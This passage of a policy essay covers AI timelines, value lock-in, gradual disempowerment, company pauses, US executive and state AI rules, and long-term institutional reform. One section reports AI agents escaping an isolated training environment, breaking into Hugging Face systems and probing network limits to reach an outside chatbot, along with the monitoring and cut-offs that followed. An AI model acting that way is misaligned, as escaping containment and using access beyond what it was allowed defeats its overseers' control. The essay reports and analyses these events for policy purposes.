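- The people who control that AI will be willing and able to use it for this purpose.

The search for drug candidates meets all three conditions. A disease may kill many people in the meantime, which is a strong reason to keep treating patients. But the chemistry will be no harder to study later, and almost any government would want the cure.

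The condition about who controls AI is easy to overlook because "aligned" in the original dilemma implicitly means "aligned with everyone". An AI that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with its user, but it won't solve the problem of dictatorship.

### How AI could make institutions permanent

Dictatorships have always ended eventually. Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI could change this by making it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. They assume AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They don't claim that anyone is likely to build one of these institutions.

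An institution could preserve its founders' goals by storing an entire AI mind that understood their intentions in detail, and starting a fresh copy whenever a hard question arose. A written constitution, by contrast, leaves gaps, and later readers can't ask the people who wrote it what they would have thought about a new case. Digital storage can make copying errors extremely rare. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, keeping three copies and going with the majority cuts the chance of an error to about 3 in a million, and keeping five cuts it to about 1 in 100 million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would spread them around the world.

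**Enforcing the goal.** The institution also needs staff who stay loyal, and Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this step. Nobody has solved alignment, but they argue that a lasting institution needs only a fairly easy version of it, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could run slow, expensive checks. If alignment fails altogether, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge rather than a return to ordinary politics.

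A loyal AI that learns about the world might also reach new values by reasoning correctly. Error correction protects stored data but wouldn't prevent this. The institution could respond by resetting its AI systems often, having unchanged copies supervise the more experienced ones, or putting decisions to a vote among many copies. As a last resort, it could ban the kinds of philosophy that might unsettle its values. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that such methods could practically eliminate drift in the AI's values, but they can't rule out sources of drift nobody has thought of. Institutions that keep reflecting on ethics might all converge on similar values, in which case only those that refused to reflect could preserve whatever values they began with.

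Past regimes fell to foreign armies, rebellions, new technology and the deaths of their leaders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. A future regime could avoid some of these threats. A world government would have no foreign enemies, an AI leader wouldn't age, and soldiers and officials couldn't switch sides if AI had replaced them.

Surveillance would deal with the remaining opponents. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour, so a full-time AI watcher for each person would have cost about $88,000 a year, even if the software had existed. The price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the watcher would cost between $300 and $15,000 a year after another decade, and AI might have made the world much richer by then.

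This step is weakest where it assumes an institution that already dominates the world, which no state has ever done. If several countries built superintelligence at about the same time, as Dan Wang expects, perhaps none would gain a large enough lead to dominate. But Finnveden and colleagues need only the weaker claim that most of the world's powers could set up such an institution together if they wanted to.

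Robin Hanson raises a related objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of an earlier book by MacAskill. He thinks MacAskill confuses two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid any change, or competition could gradually make the "fittest" values the most common. The difference matters for planning because today's institutions could decide which values an immortal power enforces, while competition may produce the same values whatever people do now.

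Permanence might not require a single ruler, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever settles a system first could keep it indefinitely, and the initial division of space could become permanent even among many independent powers with no agreement between them.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill also estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely good and bad outcomes still differ, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he lists possible causes, including a worldwide concentration of power, the first immortal beings and institutions enforced by AI. He is not very confident that any of these will happen. The estimate is one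 philosopher's judgement, but the case for acting early holds even if the estimate is far too high.

### Why lock-in can reverse the discount

Lock-in can raise a project's retained share (k) above 1. Suppose a country adopts a good limit on its leaders' power that would normally last 50 years before repeal. If AI arrives while the limit is in force, there is a 2% chance that the limit lasts 10,000 years and a 98% chance that it still lasts 50. Its expected life is then (0.98 × 50) + (0.02 × 10,000), or 249 years, so AI's arrival makes the reform about five times as valuable.

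This result depends heavily on the rate of pure time preference. At the British government's rate of 1.5% a year, 10,000 years of steady benefit is worth less than twice as much as 50 years, so the 2% chance of lock-in adds less than 2% to the reform's value. With no time preference, which Gollier recommends between generations, the fivefold increase remains. A finance ministry and a longtermist foundation could therefore agree on all the facts about AI but reach opposite conclusions about the reform.

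For planners who care about distant generations as much as present ones, what exists at the transition could matter more than anything people do later, since later people may be unable to change it. A shorter timeline is then a reason to finish reforms with such lasting effects sooner. It doesn't make the pension savings of 2056 more important, because nobody expects a particular retirement age to be permanent.

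A badly drafted constitution has the same 2% chance of surviving for 10,000 years as a good one, so haste could do enormous harm. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution resistant to all changes except those people endorse, such as changes made through democratic votes or moral reflection. A planner unsure which values are right could put most effort into keeping elections and free debate working, which would let later generations correct this one's mistakes.

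### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control permanently even if no human or AI sets out to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they have needed people to function. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Companies need workers, whose wages pay for most of what companies sell. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and that share has changed little in over a century.

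Votes and boycotts give people some control over governments and companies, but Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed by them gives people at least as much. Their main evidence comes from "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or similar sources. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If AI did most of the work, every government could come to resemble a rentier state. Replacing police and soldiers with AI would also remove a safeguard, because human ones sometimes refuse orders.

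Competition would push governments and companies to hand decisions to AI even if they disliked doing so. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a country might fear falling behind its rivals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an early stage of this change, in which teams of humans and AI assistants outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

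Obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers but depend entirely on a state that no longer needs them. All of this could happen even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked, so alignment in that sense wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

Tom Davidson gives the best reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that some would still own companies and could have AI invest their money. Governments could tax whatever AI earned for itself. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and strong reasons to cooperate to keep it. Davidson therefore expects a small group of people to end up with power, unless AI is misaligned. He guesses that extreme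 concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misalignment are each about ten times more likely than everyone losing power even though alignment is solved.

Davidson is probably right that some people would stay in charge for a long time, though people can keep formal authority after they lose real control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. However, Parliament fought one king and drove out another as the monarchy lost its power, so the history also suggests that rulers resist when they see their power going. The dispute matters less than it seems for ordinary citizens, because they lose their influence whether or not some people keep real control.

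Davidson also thinks society can wait to address gradual disempowerment, because it would unfold slowly enough for people to study it as it happened and use powerful AI to respond. This is persuasive if the public still has leverage when the harm becomes obvious. But strikes work only while employers need workers, and tax revolts work only while the government needs the tax. Both would become less effective while people were still learning what was wrong. The small group that Davidson expects to hold power would also have the best AI, and would have less reason than anyone else to give power back.

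Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also push back by reinterpreting what is happening to them, forming movements and fighting over technology, sometimes before it has arrived. He expects this resistance to open up different futures or reverse the trend, and thinks fear of advanced AI could cause a major upheaval by itself. If he is right, a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely. His criticism also suggests that resistance has its best chance of working before governments can do without the people resisting.

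*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Citizens who had lost most of their influence but could still vote out their government would not meet that definition.

### Three test cases

**Separation of powers.** Most democracies divide power between a legislature, an executive and courts, so that each can restrain the others. Protecting this arrangement meets none of the three conditions for leaving a problem to AI. A leader could use fairly limited AI to overturn it, and people will find it harder to agree on new limits once they know who would lose by them. A leader who did overturn it would then control the AI that might have repaired the damage.

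The written rules also depend on human participation. A president who defies a court needs thousands of officials and soldiers to go along with it, and some may refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and always followed orders, the constitution could lose its main protection without any change to its text. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if its instructions are to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Somebody has to decide how sure the AI must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Both parties have reason to settle this while neither knows who will be president when such an order comes.

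A child who starts school at five in 2026 will leave at eighteen in 2039, a year after Ord's median date for transformative AI. Schools can safely put off many decisions about which job skills to teach, because they can revise a syllabus fairly quickly and nobody knows which jobs will remain.

There is less time to teach people to judge what AI tells them. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues for teaching this skill, but not for making students do by hand everything that AI can do. The need is greatest when AI shapes an important decision, others treat its output as proof of human judgement, and the people affected must be able to ask for reasons or refuse, as when a patient questions a treatment plan. AI tutors might teach such skills faster than schools do now, but people who have never learned to question AI may not notice that they need to learn.

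Governments may also become less willing to pay for schools. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states invested in public education partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. If that need disappears, schools will depend more on existing laws and public expectations.

However, curriculum reform is also slow to take effect. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, nobody taught under a new primary-school syllabus will be old enough to vote or hold office, and training adults would do more good. The case for starting now is strongest for medium timelines, in which today's pupils will be young adults when the main decisions are made.

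A new sea wall that a city expects to need by 2060, and could build in fifteen years, comes close to meeting all three conditions for leaving a problem to advanced AI. AI engineers and construction robots might make the wall far cheaper, and nobody gains lasting power by leaving it unbuilt. Most governments, including many bad ones, would want to keep the city dry.

The city could therefore wait until 2045 before committing most of the money. On Ord's forecast, there is roughly a 40% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by then, and in that case the city would build the wall by ordinary means. In the meantime, developers might put houses on the only suitable strip of land, so the council should reserve it now. Any district that will flood in the 2030s needs protection sooner, because transformative AI may not arrive before the flooding.

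## What can quick stabilising measures achieve?

A country that wants new constitutional limits on leaders who control powerful AI might need ten years to agree on them. On either Ord's or Kokotajlo's forecast, such AI may well have arrived by then. A measure that takes one year has about a 96% chance of being ready in time on Ord's forecast, and about 90% on Kokotajlo's.

The main argument for stabilising measures is that they are fast, because they rely on institutions that already exist. They also need fewer people to agree. Amending the US Constitution takes the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 states, while a company can stop training a model on one executive's order. A temporary measure that turns out badly is also easier to correct than a permanent reform, which matters when nobody knows what the next generation of AI will do.

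### Pauses by AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since paused work twice. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause, which stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the paper came out in August.

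The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. OpenAI was training an agent to find obscure information without internet access. When its searches failed, the agent probed the network restrictions until it reached an outside chatbot, tested it with a simple question, and sent it 18 more requests for help. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, an automatic cut-off failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October.

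OpenAI now trains its most capable models in an "offline world" of stored web pages, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Each model must pass a safety review before employees use it and another before the public does. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet the company's standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

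These events are good evidence that companies can correct quick measures quickly. After the July breach, OpenAI removed some routes its models might use to reach the internet but kept others, including services for jobs such as logging. AI agents it assigned to look for weaknesses found them in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI went from a partial fix to a complete cut-off in about three months, a speed few legislatures could match. But the first fix lasted only about two months, and its failure did little harm partly because the agent that gained access used it only to get help with a search.

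Neither pause bound any other company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work but neither was stopping. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, and Engadget notes that the company hasn't specified what improvements would justify restoring internet access. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

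Anthropic has postponed pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next flagship from November to January. Its smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The delay is at least six weeks, or about a ninth of a year. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

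Companies can get further by acting together. On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that they promised internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. Within two months, OpenAI had agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its models and systems, partly to meet this commitment (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them). But the accord creates no legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

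### Government control over releases

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Section 3(c) rules out treating the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

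On 12 June, the government used a much stronger tool. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released days earlier. Because the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, Anthropic cut off access for everyone. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 provide information about software weaknesses, but that one security expert thought this information would help defenders far more than attackers.

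Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US institutions. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

No statute could have worked as quickly as that letter. But reviewing models before release doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own research, and an intelligence explosion would begin with such a model. The letter also didn't restrict Chinese developers. On 16 July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. Moonshot promised to let anyone download the full model by the end of the month, and no government can withdraw a model once people have copies of it.

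### State laws

State legislatures have been slower than the White House, but their rules are public and apply to every company that meets the definition. The details of the New York and Illinois laws come from two summaries, *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties for large developers |
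|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 |

California's SB 53 took about a year to go from introduction to entry into force, or almost two years counting the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

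The law has already changed what companies publish. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI wrote a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53 and a European code of practice. But SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, so a company can comply by publishing modest promises and keeping them. Audits should make it harder for companies to exaggerate, but Illinois won't require the first ones until 2028, the year Kokotajlo's reported forecast peaks.

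### Support for displaced workers

Governments have done much less for people who lose their jobs to AI. The WARN Act, a 1988 federal law, generally requires large American employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Representative Lori Trahan wants to require employers to disclose when AI is the reason, so that Congress can anticipate disruption. She argues that "job training after the fact is not a policy" (quoted by Zvi, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*).

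Disclosure warns Congress but doesn't replace workers' lost income. The pay top-ups and automatic triggers that Dynan and colleagues suggest would do more, though their cost to the budget depends on how many people stop working. Congress has shown that it can pay people quickly, adding $600 a week to unemployment benefits in March 2020, within weeks of the pandemic reaching the United States. But the pandemic closed workplaces everywhere at once. If AI removes jobs one department at a time, as Chinese imports removed them one factory at a time, Congress may never see an obvious emergency. This possibility makes automatic triggers more useful than a promise to act when needed.

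Even generous support would not change who owns AI, so it would leave in place the dependence on the state that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Tools, triggers and speed limits

MacAskill and Moorhouse would prepare governments as well as restrain companies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they propose building and testing AI tools for assessing evidence, negotiating and advising decision-makers, so that they are widely used before events speed up. Governments would also need to remove the rules that stop officials from using these tools. Such software might take months to build. But the accord, the executive order and the state laws are all meant to control AI companies and would do little to help a ministry use AI well.

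They also favour agreed trigger points, which commit people in advance to act when AI reaches a certain level. OpenAI has set trigger points for itself. On 7 August, it determined that its Astra models might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety rules, and began monitoring all use of them with tools. The company estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Because the threshold was already set, staff didn't have to argue about whether using that much computing power was justified. However, OpenAI both measured the model and wrote the threshold, and by 18 August it was rewriting the rules, most of which dated from 2023.

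A third proposal is to slow the fastest phase of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic is testing a small version. After training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model in research to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days after a large advance, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

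A fixed wait has little effect while progress is slow. If a new generation takes two years to build, a 90-day wait adds about an eighth. But if AI researchers cut the time to one month, the wait would stretch each generation to four months, and the company would get through three a year instead of twelve. The same rule therefore slows development only a little now, and slows it most when it is most dangerous. The rule limits the number of steps but not their size, and a company might avoid it by making many improvements that each look too small to count.

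### Amodei's case for limited rules

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that governments should intervene "as surgically as possible". He supports binding rules but worries that they can destroy economic value, provoke a backlash or worsen the problem they are meant to solve, especially when the technology is changing fast. Such rules also coerce people who doubt the danger and might turn out to be right. He therefore wants governments to begin with limited rules and see whether the evidence supports stronger ones.

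Amodei's views have since changed in the way this approach would suggest. When he wrote that essay, he thought much stronger action would need better evidence of imminent danger. By September, he was citing the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in AI research as reasons to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he now wants authorities to be able to block training and internal use as well as public release.

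Waiting for evidence works only if people can survive the warning. The Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but Amodei himself worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Limited rules are a reasonable start only if governments can strengthen them faster than the danger grows. Zvi calls even the best current company practices "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

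### What the next government can undo

President Biden issued a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule that would have created a legal category for the weights of AI models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An essay in the Harvard Law Review suggests that without this category, existing export law was an awkward fit for the government's action against Anthropic a year later.

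The 2026 executive order could go the same way. Even on Kokotajlo's reported forecast, expert-level AI will probably arrive after the current presidential term ends. A future president could keep the order, but nobody can count on that.

The order's defenders can reply that some of the work done under it will outlast it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that the order lays the groundwork for binding rules, because it calls for a government benchmark that can measure when a model becomes dangerous. A later government could use that benchmark under a different law. Reversibility also has advantages, since it lets a government repeal its predecessor's bad rules as well as its good ones.

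State laws are harder for a president to undo, but Congress could override them. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. The policy analyst Dean Ball, also quoted by Zvi, argues that developing frontier AI is plainly interstate commerce and needs a single federal law that replaces state rules.

### Rules written for today's companies

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These thresholds single out today's leading companies. But MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continues for three years, a company could use about 4% of the computing power to match a model trained at the threshold today, and the law wouldn't cover the new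 model.

The best argument for such thresholds is that new dangers usually appear first in the largest models, so rules for the leading developers give everyone else time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. California must also review its definitions every year from 2027. But smaller developers are not far behind. In July 2026, US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier, according to the National Law Review. A lot of software can be repaired in six months, but a country would need longer to rebuild its defences against engineered diseases.

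### A licensing system without a licensing law

Congress has never passed a law requiring AI companies to get a licence before releasing a model. In October, Conner (2026) argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the United States had acquired such a system anyway. The government hadn't published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether companies could still share models with other governments.

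The system grew out of a few weeks of pressure. The executive order asked companies to cooperate, and the letter to Anthropic then showed what the government could do to a company it was unhappy with. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI complied but said this shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) thinks companies have probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. She warns that White House discretion could become the permanent way of governing frontier AI.

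Export controls have outlasted their legal basis before. When the law behind the main US export rules expired in 2001, President Bush kept them in force by declaring a national emergency. Presidents renewed that emergency every year until Congress passed a new law in 2018.

Defenders of the rules could fairly say that the emergency kept useful controls alive while Congress failed to act. Some power to stop dangerous releases also has wide support. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle, and Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe ones, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. According to an article in Just Security, courts would quickly stop any permit system without a basis in statute. But courts act only when somebody sues, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill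 for its next release has a strong reason not to sue.

De Mooy proposes publishing the level of ability that triggers a review, along with deadlines and outcomes, while keeping the tests secret. American export rules for encryption have long worked this way, letting companies look up the key length at which controls began. Congress could also set an expiry date for any power to block a model, so that keeping the power would require a new vote. The $600 unemployment payments of 2020 stopped on schedule because Congress had written the end date into the law.

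## Can institutions and culture be reformed deeply in time?

An expiry date can stop an emergency power from becoming permanent, but it doesn't change the incentives of the government that asked for the power. Ministers still face an election within a few years, and their successors can still undo what they did. Advocates of deep reform think quick measures need replacing so often because they limit a danger without changing the incentives that produced it.

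In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill trace political short-termism to what politicians know, what they want and the institutions they work in. Politicians know less about 2050 than about next year, so they have some reason to give later benefits less weight. They also make mistakes, such as expecting the next crisis to resemble the last one. John and MacAskill suggest that decision-makers may have assumed COVID-19 would behave like SARS and MERS instead of using its own transmission and death rates. Like most people, politicians are also impatient and care most about those they know.

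Institutions make long-term planning even harder. Elected officials usually look two to five years ahead, and official estimates of a law's cost typically cover no more than ten years, so a government can look prudent by delaying costs beyond that period. Governments also cannot bind their successors, so workers who would accept a later retirement age to protect pensions in 2056 may still oppose it if they expect a government in 2035 to spend the savings on something else.

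This explains well why long-term policy is rare, but it doesn't show that patches always fail. In 1987, governments with ordinary election cycles agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The layer is now recovering. It helped that few companies made the chemicals and that those companies could develop substitutes. Deep reform matters more for problems without those advantages.

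### Four proposals

John and MacAskill propose four reforms. They think governments could start on three right away, and they offer the fourth as something to work towards over decades or centuries.

The first is a set of research institutes inside government that publish regular reports on long-term trends and on the likely effects of proposed laws. Better information should make later benefits less uncertain, and public reports should make it easier for voters to punish a government that ignored a warning. The institutes would choose their own subjects, so that politicians couldn't steer them away from awkward ones. From 1972 to 1995, the US Congress had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies. Congress closed it even though 91% of congressional staff in a 1990 survey rated its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis credited its work on synthetic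 fuels with helping to save about $60 billion.

A futures assembly would be a permanent body of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot and told to advise on behalf of future generations. Members would earn about as much as national legislators and serve for around two years, which is long enough to learn the subject but leaves lobbyists little time to win them over. They would have no voters or donors to please. The government could reject their advice, but only by publicly overruling a representative sample of the public. No country had tried such an assembly when John and MacAskill wrote, but they point to temporary ones such as Ireland's, which met from 2016 and led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion.

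Posterity impact statements would extend the environmental assessments that many countries already require for projects such as dams and motorways. Legislators would have to publish a forecast of the long-term effects of any bill that mattered beyond the next few years. The sponsors of a harmful bill might face only embarrassment, or they might have to pay an insurance premium against the expected damage. A bill introduced in the British House of Lords would have made public bodies look at least 25 years ahead, but it hasn't become law.

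The most radical proposal is an upper house of parliament devoted entirely to future generations, with the power to block laws. Its members would mostly be citizens chosen by lot, along with some experts. They would work towards measurable long-term targets, and their pensions would depend on how well things turned out. In 2060, for example, the house would judge the members who served in 2030 and set their pensions, knowing that a later house would judge that decision too. Each generation of members would therefore have a reason to think about the next.

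Those pensions would matter little to members who expected AI to transform society before 2060. Choosing members by lot also shifts power to their staff and to the body that sets the targets, because newcomers who serve briefly depend on both. Lobbyists would concentrate on those two groups. Future people can't complain if somebody misrepresents them. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and say it would need a culture more concerned with the long term than any modern country has.

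John and MacAskill prefer to start with weak bodies because strong ones haven't lasted. Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations existed from 2001 to 2006 and Hungary's from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill conclude that bodies with vetoes or similar powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government. They hope modest reforms will shift opinion enough for stronger ones to last, since research suggests that laws influence what people consider acceptable.

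### Wales after ten years

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 is the best-known attempt to make ordinary government consider future generations. It gives public bodies seven goals, including a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales. They must set objectives that contribute to these goals, take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives, and balance present needs with later ones. A Future Generations Commissioner advises public bodies and reviews what they do.

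Two official evaluations agree on the results of Wales' Well-being of Future Generations Act. Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) found that the act was influencing conversations, longer-term planning and some daily decisions, but was not driving the system-wide change its designers intended. Some public bodies had given it little or no explicit thought. Only two of four new regional committees published their objectives by the legal deadline. Several obstacles that the auditor had identified in 2020 remained in 2025.

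*Fit for the Future?* (2026), from an inquiry by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd (the Welsh Parliament), reports mixed progress and low public awareness. Witnesses described box-ticking, and one warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials use the act's vocabulary while working against its aims. The commissioner has about £1.6 million a year to influence a public sector that spends nearly £30 billion. He can review a public body but can't take it to court, and an accounting rule stops him from carrying money over from one year to the next to pay for reviews.

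Nobody can say with confidence what Wales would look like without the act, because a pandemic, Brexit and inflation have also affected the country since it passed. The Welsh Government's *Wellbeing of Wales Report 2025* finds that half of 20 assessments of progress towards national milestones have improved since 2015. But about 11,200 homeless people were living in temporary accommodation in January 2025, more than three times as many as in the summer of 2020, according to Audit Wales. Spending on prevention is a more direct test, because prevention is one of the working methods the act prescribes. The health service cut this spending while struggling with urgent care, a decision the commissioner called "an act of collective self-sabotage", according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*.

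The act's defenders say that critics expect too much too soon. The minister responsible told the inquiry that the government had always planned a 20-year programme of cultural change. This defence is fair, but it means the act would not have its full effect until the mid-2030s, by which time Ord puts the chance that transformative AI has arrived at nearly even. The committee wants the next government to strengthen the act before the 2030 election and to consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges. If the government made these changes, Wales would have taken 15 years to add the enforcement that sceptics wanted.

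### A Finnish committee and a UN declaration

Finland's parliament created a temporary Committee for the Future in 1993, during a deep recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members mainly respond to the government's report on the future, which appears once per parliamentary term, and run their own research projects. They don't handle bills. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, counted 82 formal statements by the committee from 2000 to 2018, one of which concerned legislation. Their interviewees said that few other MPs had time for the committee's long reports.

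The committee's influence seems to come through its members' later careers. Four of the six prime ministers appointed since 2000 had served on it, and one of them, Juha Sipilä, later launched policies on themes he had studied there. But ambitious politicians might have joined anyway, so this is weak evidence of the committee's influence. Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025), in *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?*, made a better comparison by following the same MPs before, during and after their time on the committee. Membership added roughly one sentence about the future for every 300 that an MP spoke in the main chamber. This effect is small, and talking more about the future doesn't necessarily change policy.

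Koskimaa and Raunio also explain that the committee has lasted because it threatens no party, minister or rival committee, so nobody gains by abolishing it. Together with the fate of the Israeli and Hungarian commissioners, this suggests that the powers that would make such a body effective also give people a reason to close it. Other countries have been slow to copy Finland. About three decades after the first committee, the United Nations University counted 17 parliamentary committees at a world summit in Chile.

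The UN has moved slowly too. Member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, three years after the Secretary-General proposed one. It isn't legally binding, and it only takes note of his plan to appoint a Special Envoy. By July 2025, officials had prepared the envoy's job description and budget for consideration "when relevant" (United Nations, *Paragraph 32(a)*). According to the UN's progress tracker, work had still not started in early 2026 on technical help for governments (United Nations, *Paragraph 30*) or on collecting material for the report on how states are carrying out the declaration (United Nations, *Paragraph 32(c)*).

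Supporters disagree about how much the missing envoy matters. SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* argues that only an envoy can provide the leadership needed for meaningful progress by the formal review in 2028. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, places more hope in quiet changes, such as a group of supportive states convened by Jamaica and the Netherlands and a network that trains UN staff to think about the future. Such changes might outlast one official's appointment, but in 2028, four years after adoption, states will mostly be reviewing preparations.

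### Reforming institutions so that they can absorb AI

All of these bodies try to make governments care more about the future. Kapoor and colleagues start instead from the concern that existing institutions may be too slow and rigid to cope with AI. They think institutions provide stability during a turbulent period but need serious reform to keep doing their jobs. They reject both the view that superintelligence will overcome every human obstacle and the opposite habit of treating present professions and procedures as fixed and making the technology fit them. Their example of the second mistake is resistance to self-driving cars even where the cars are safer than human drivers.

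They also want resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, to become central to AI safety, with alignment as one defence among many. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so safeguards built into the leading models won't protect people from other models. If criminals used a freely downloadable model to attack hospitals, better alignment at OpenAI wouldn't stop them, but hospitals with tested backups could keep treating patients.

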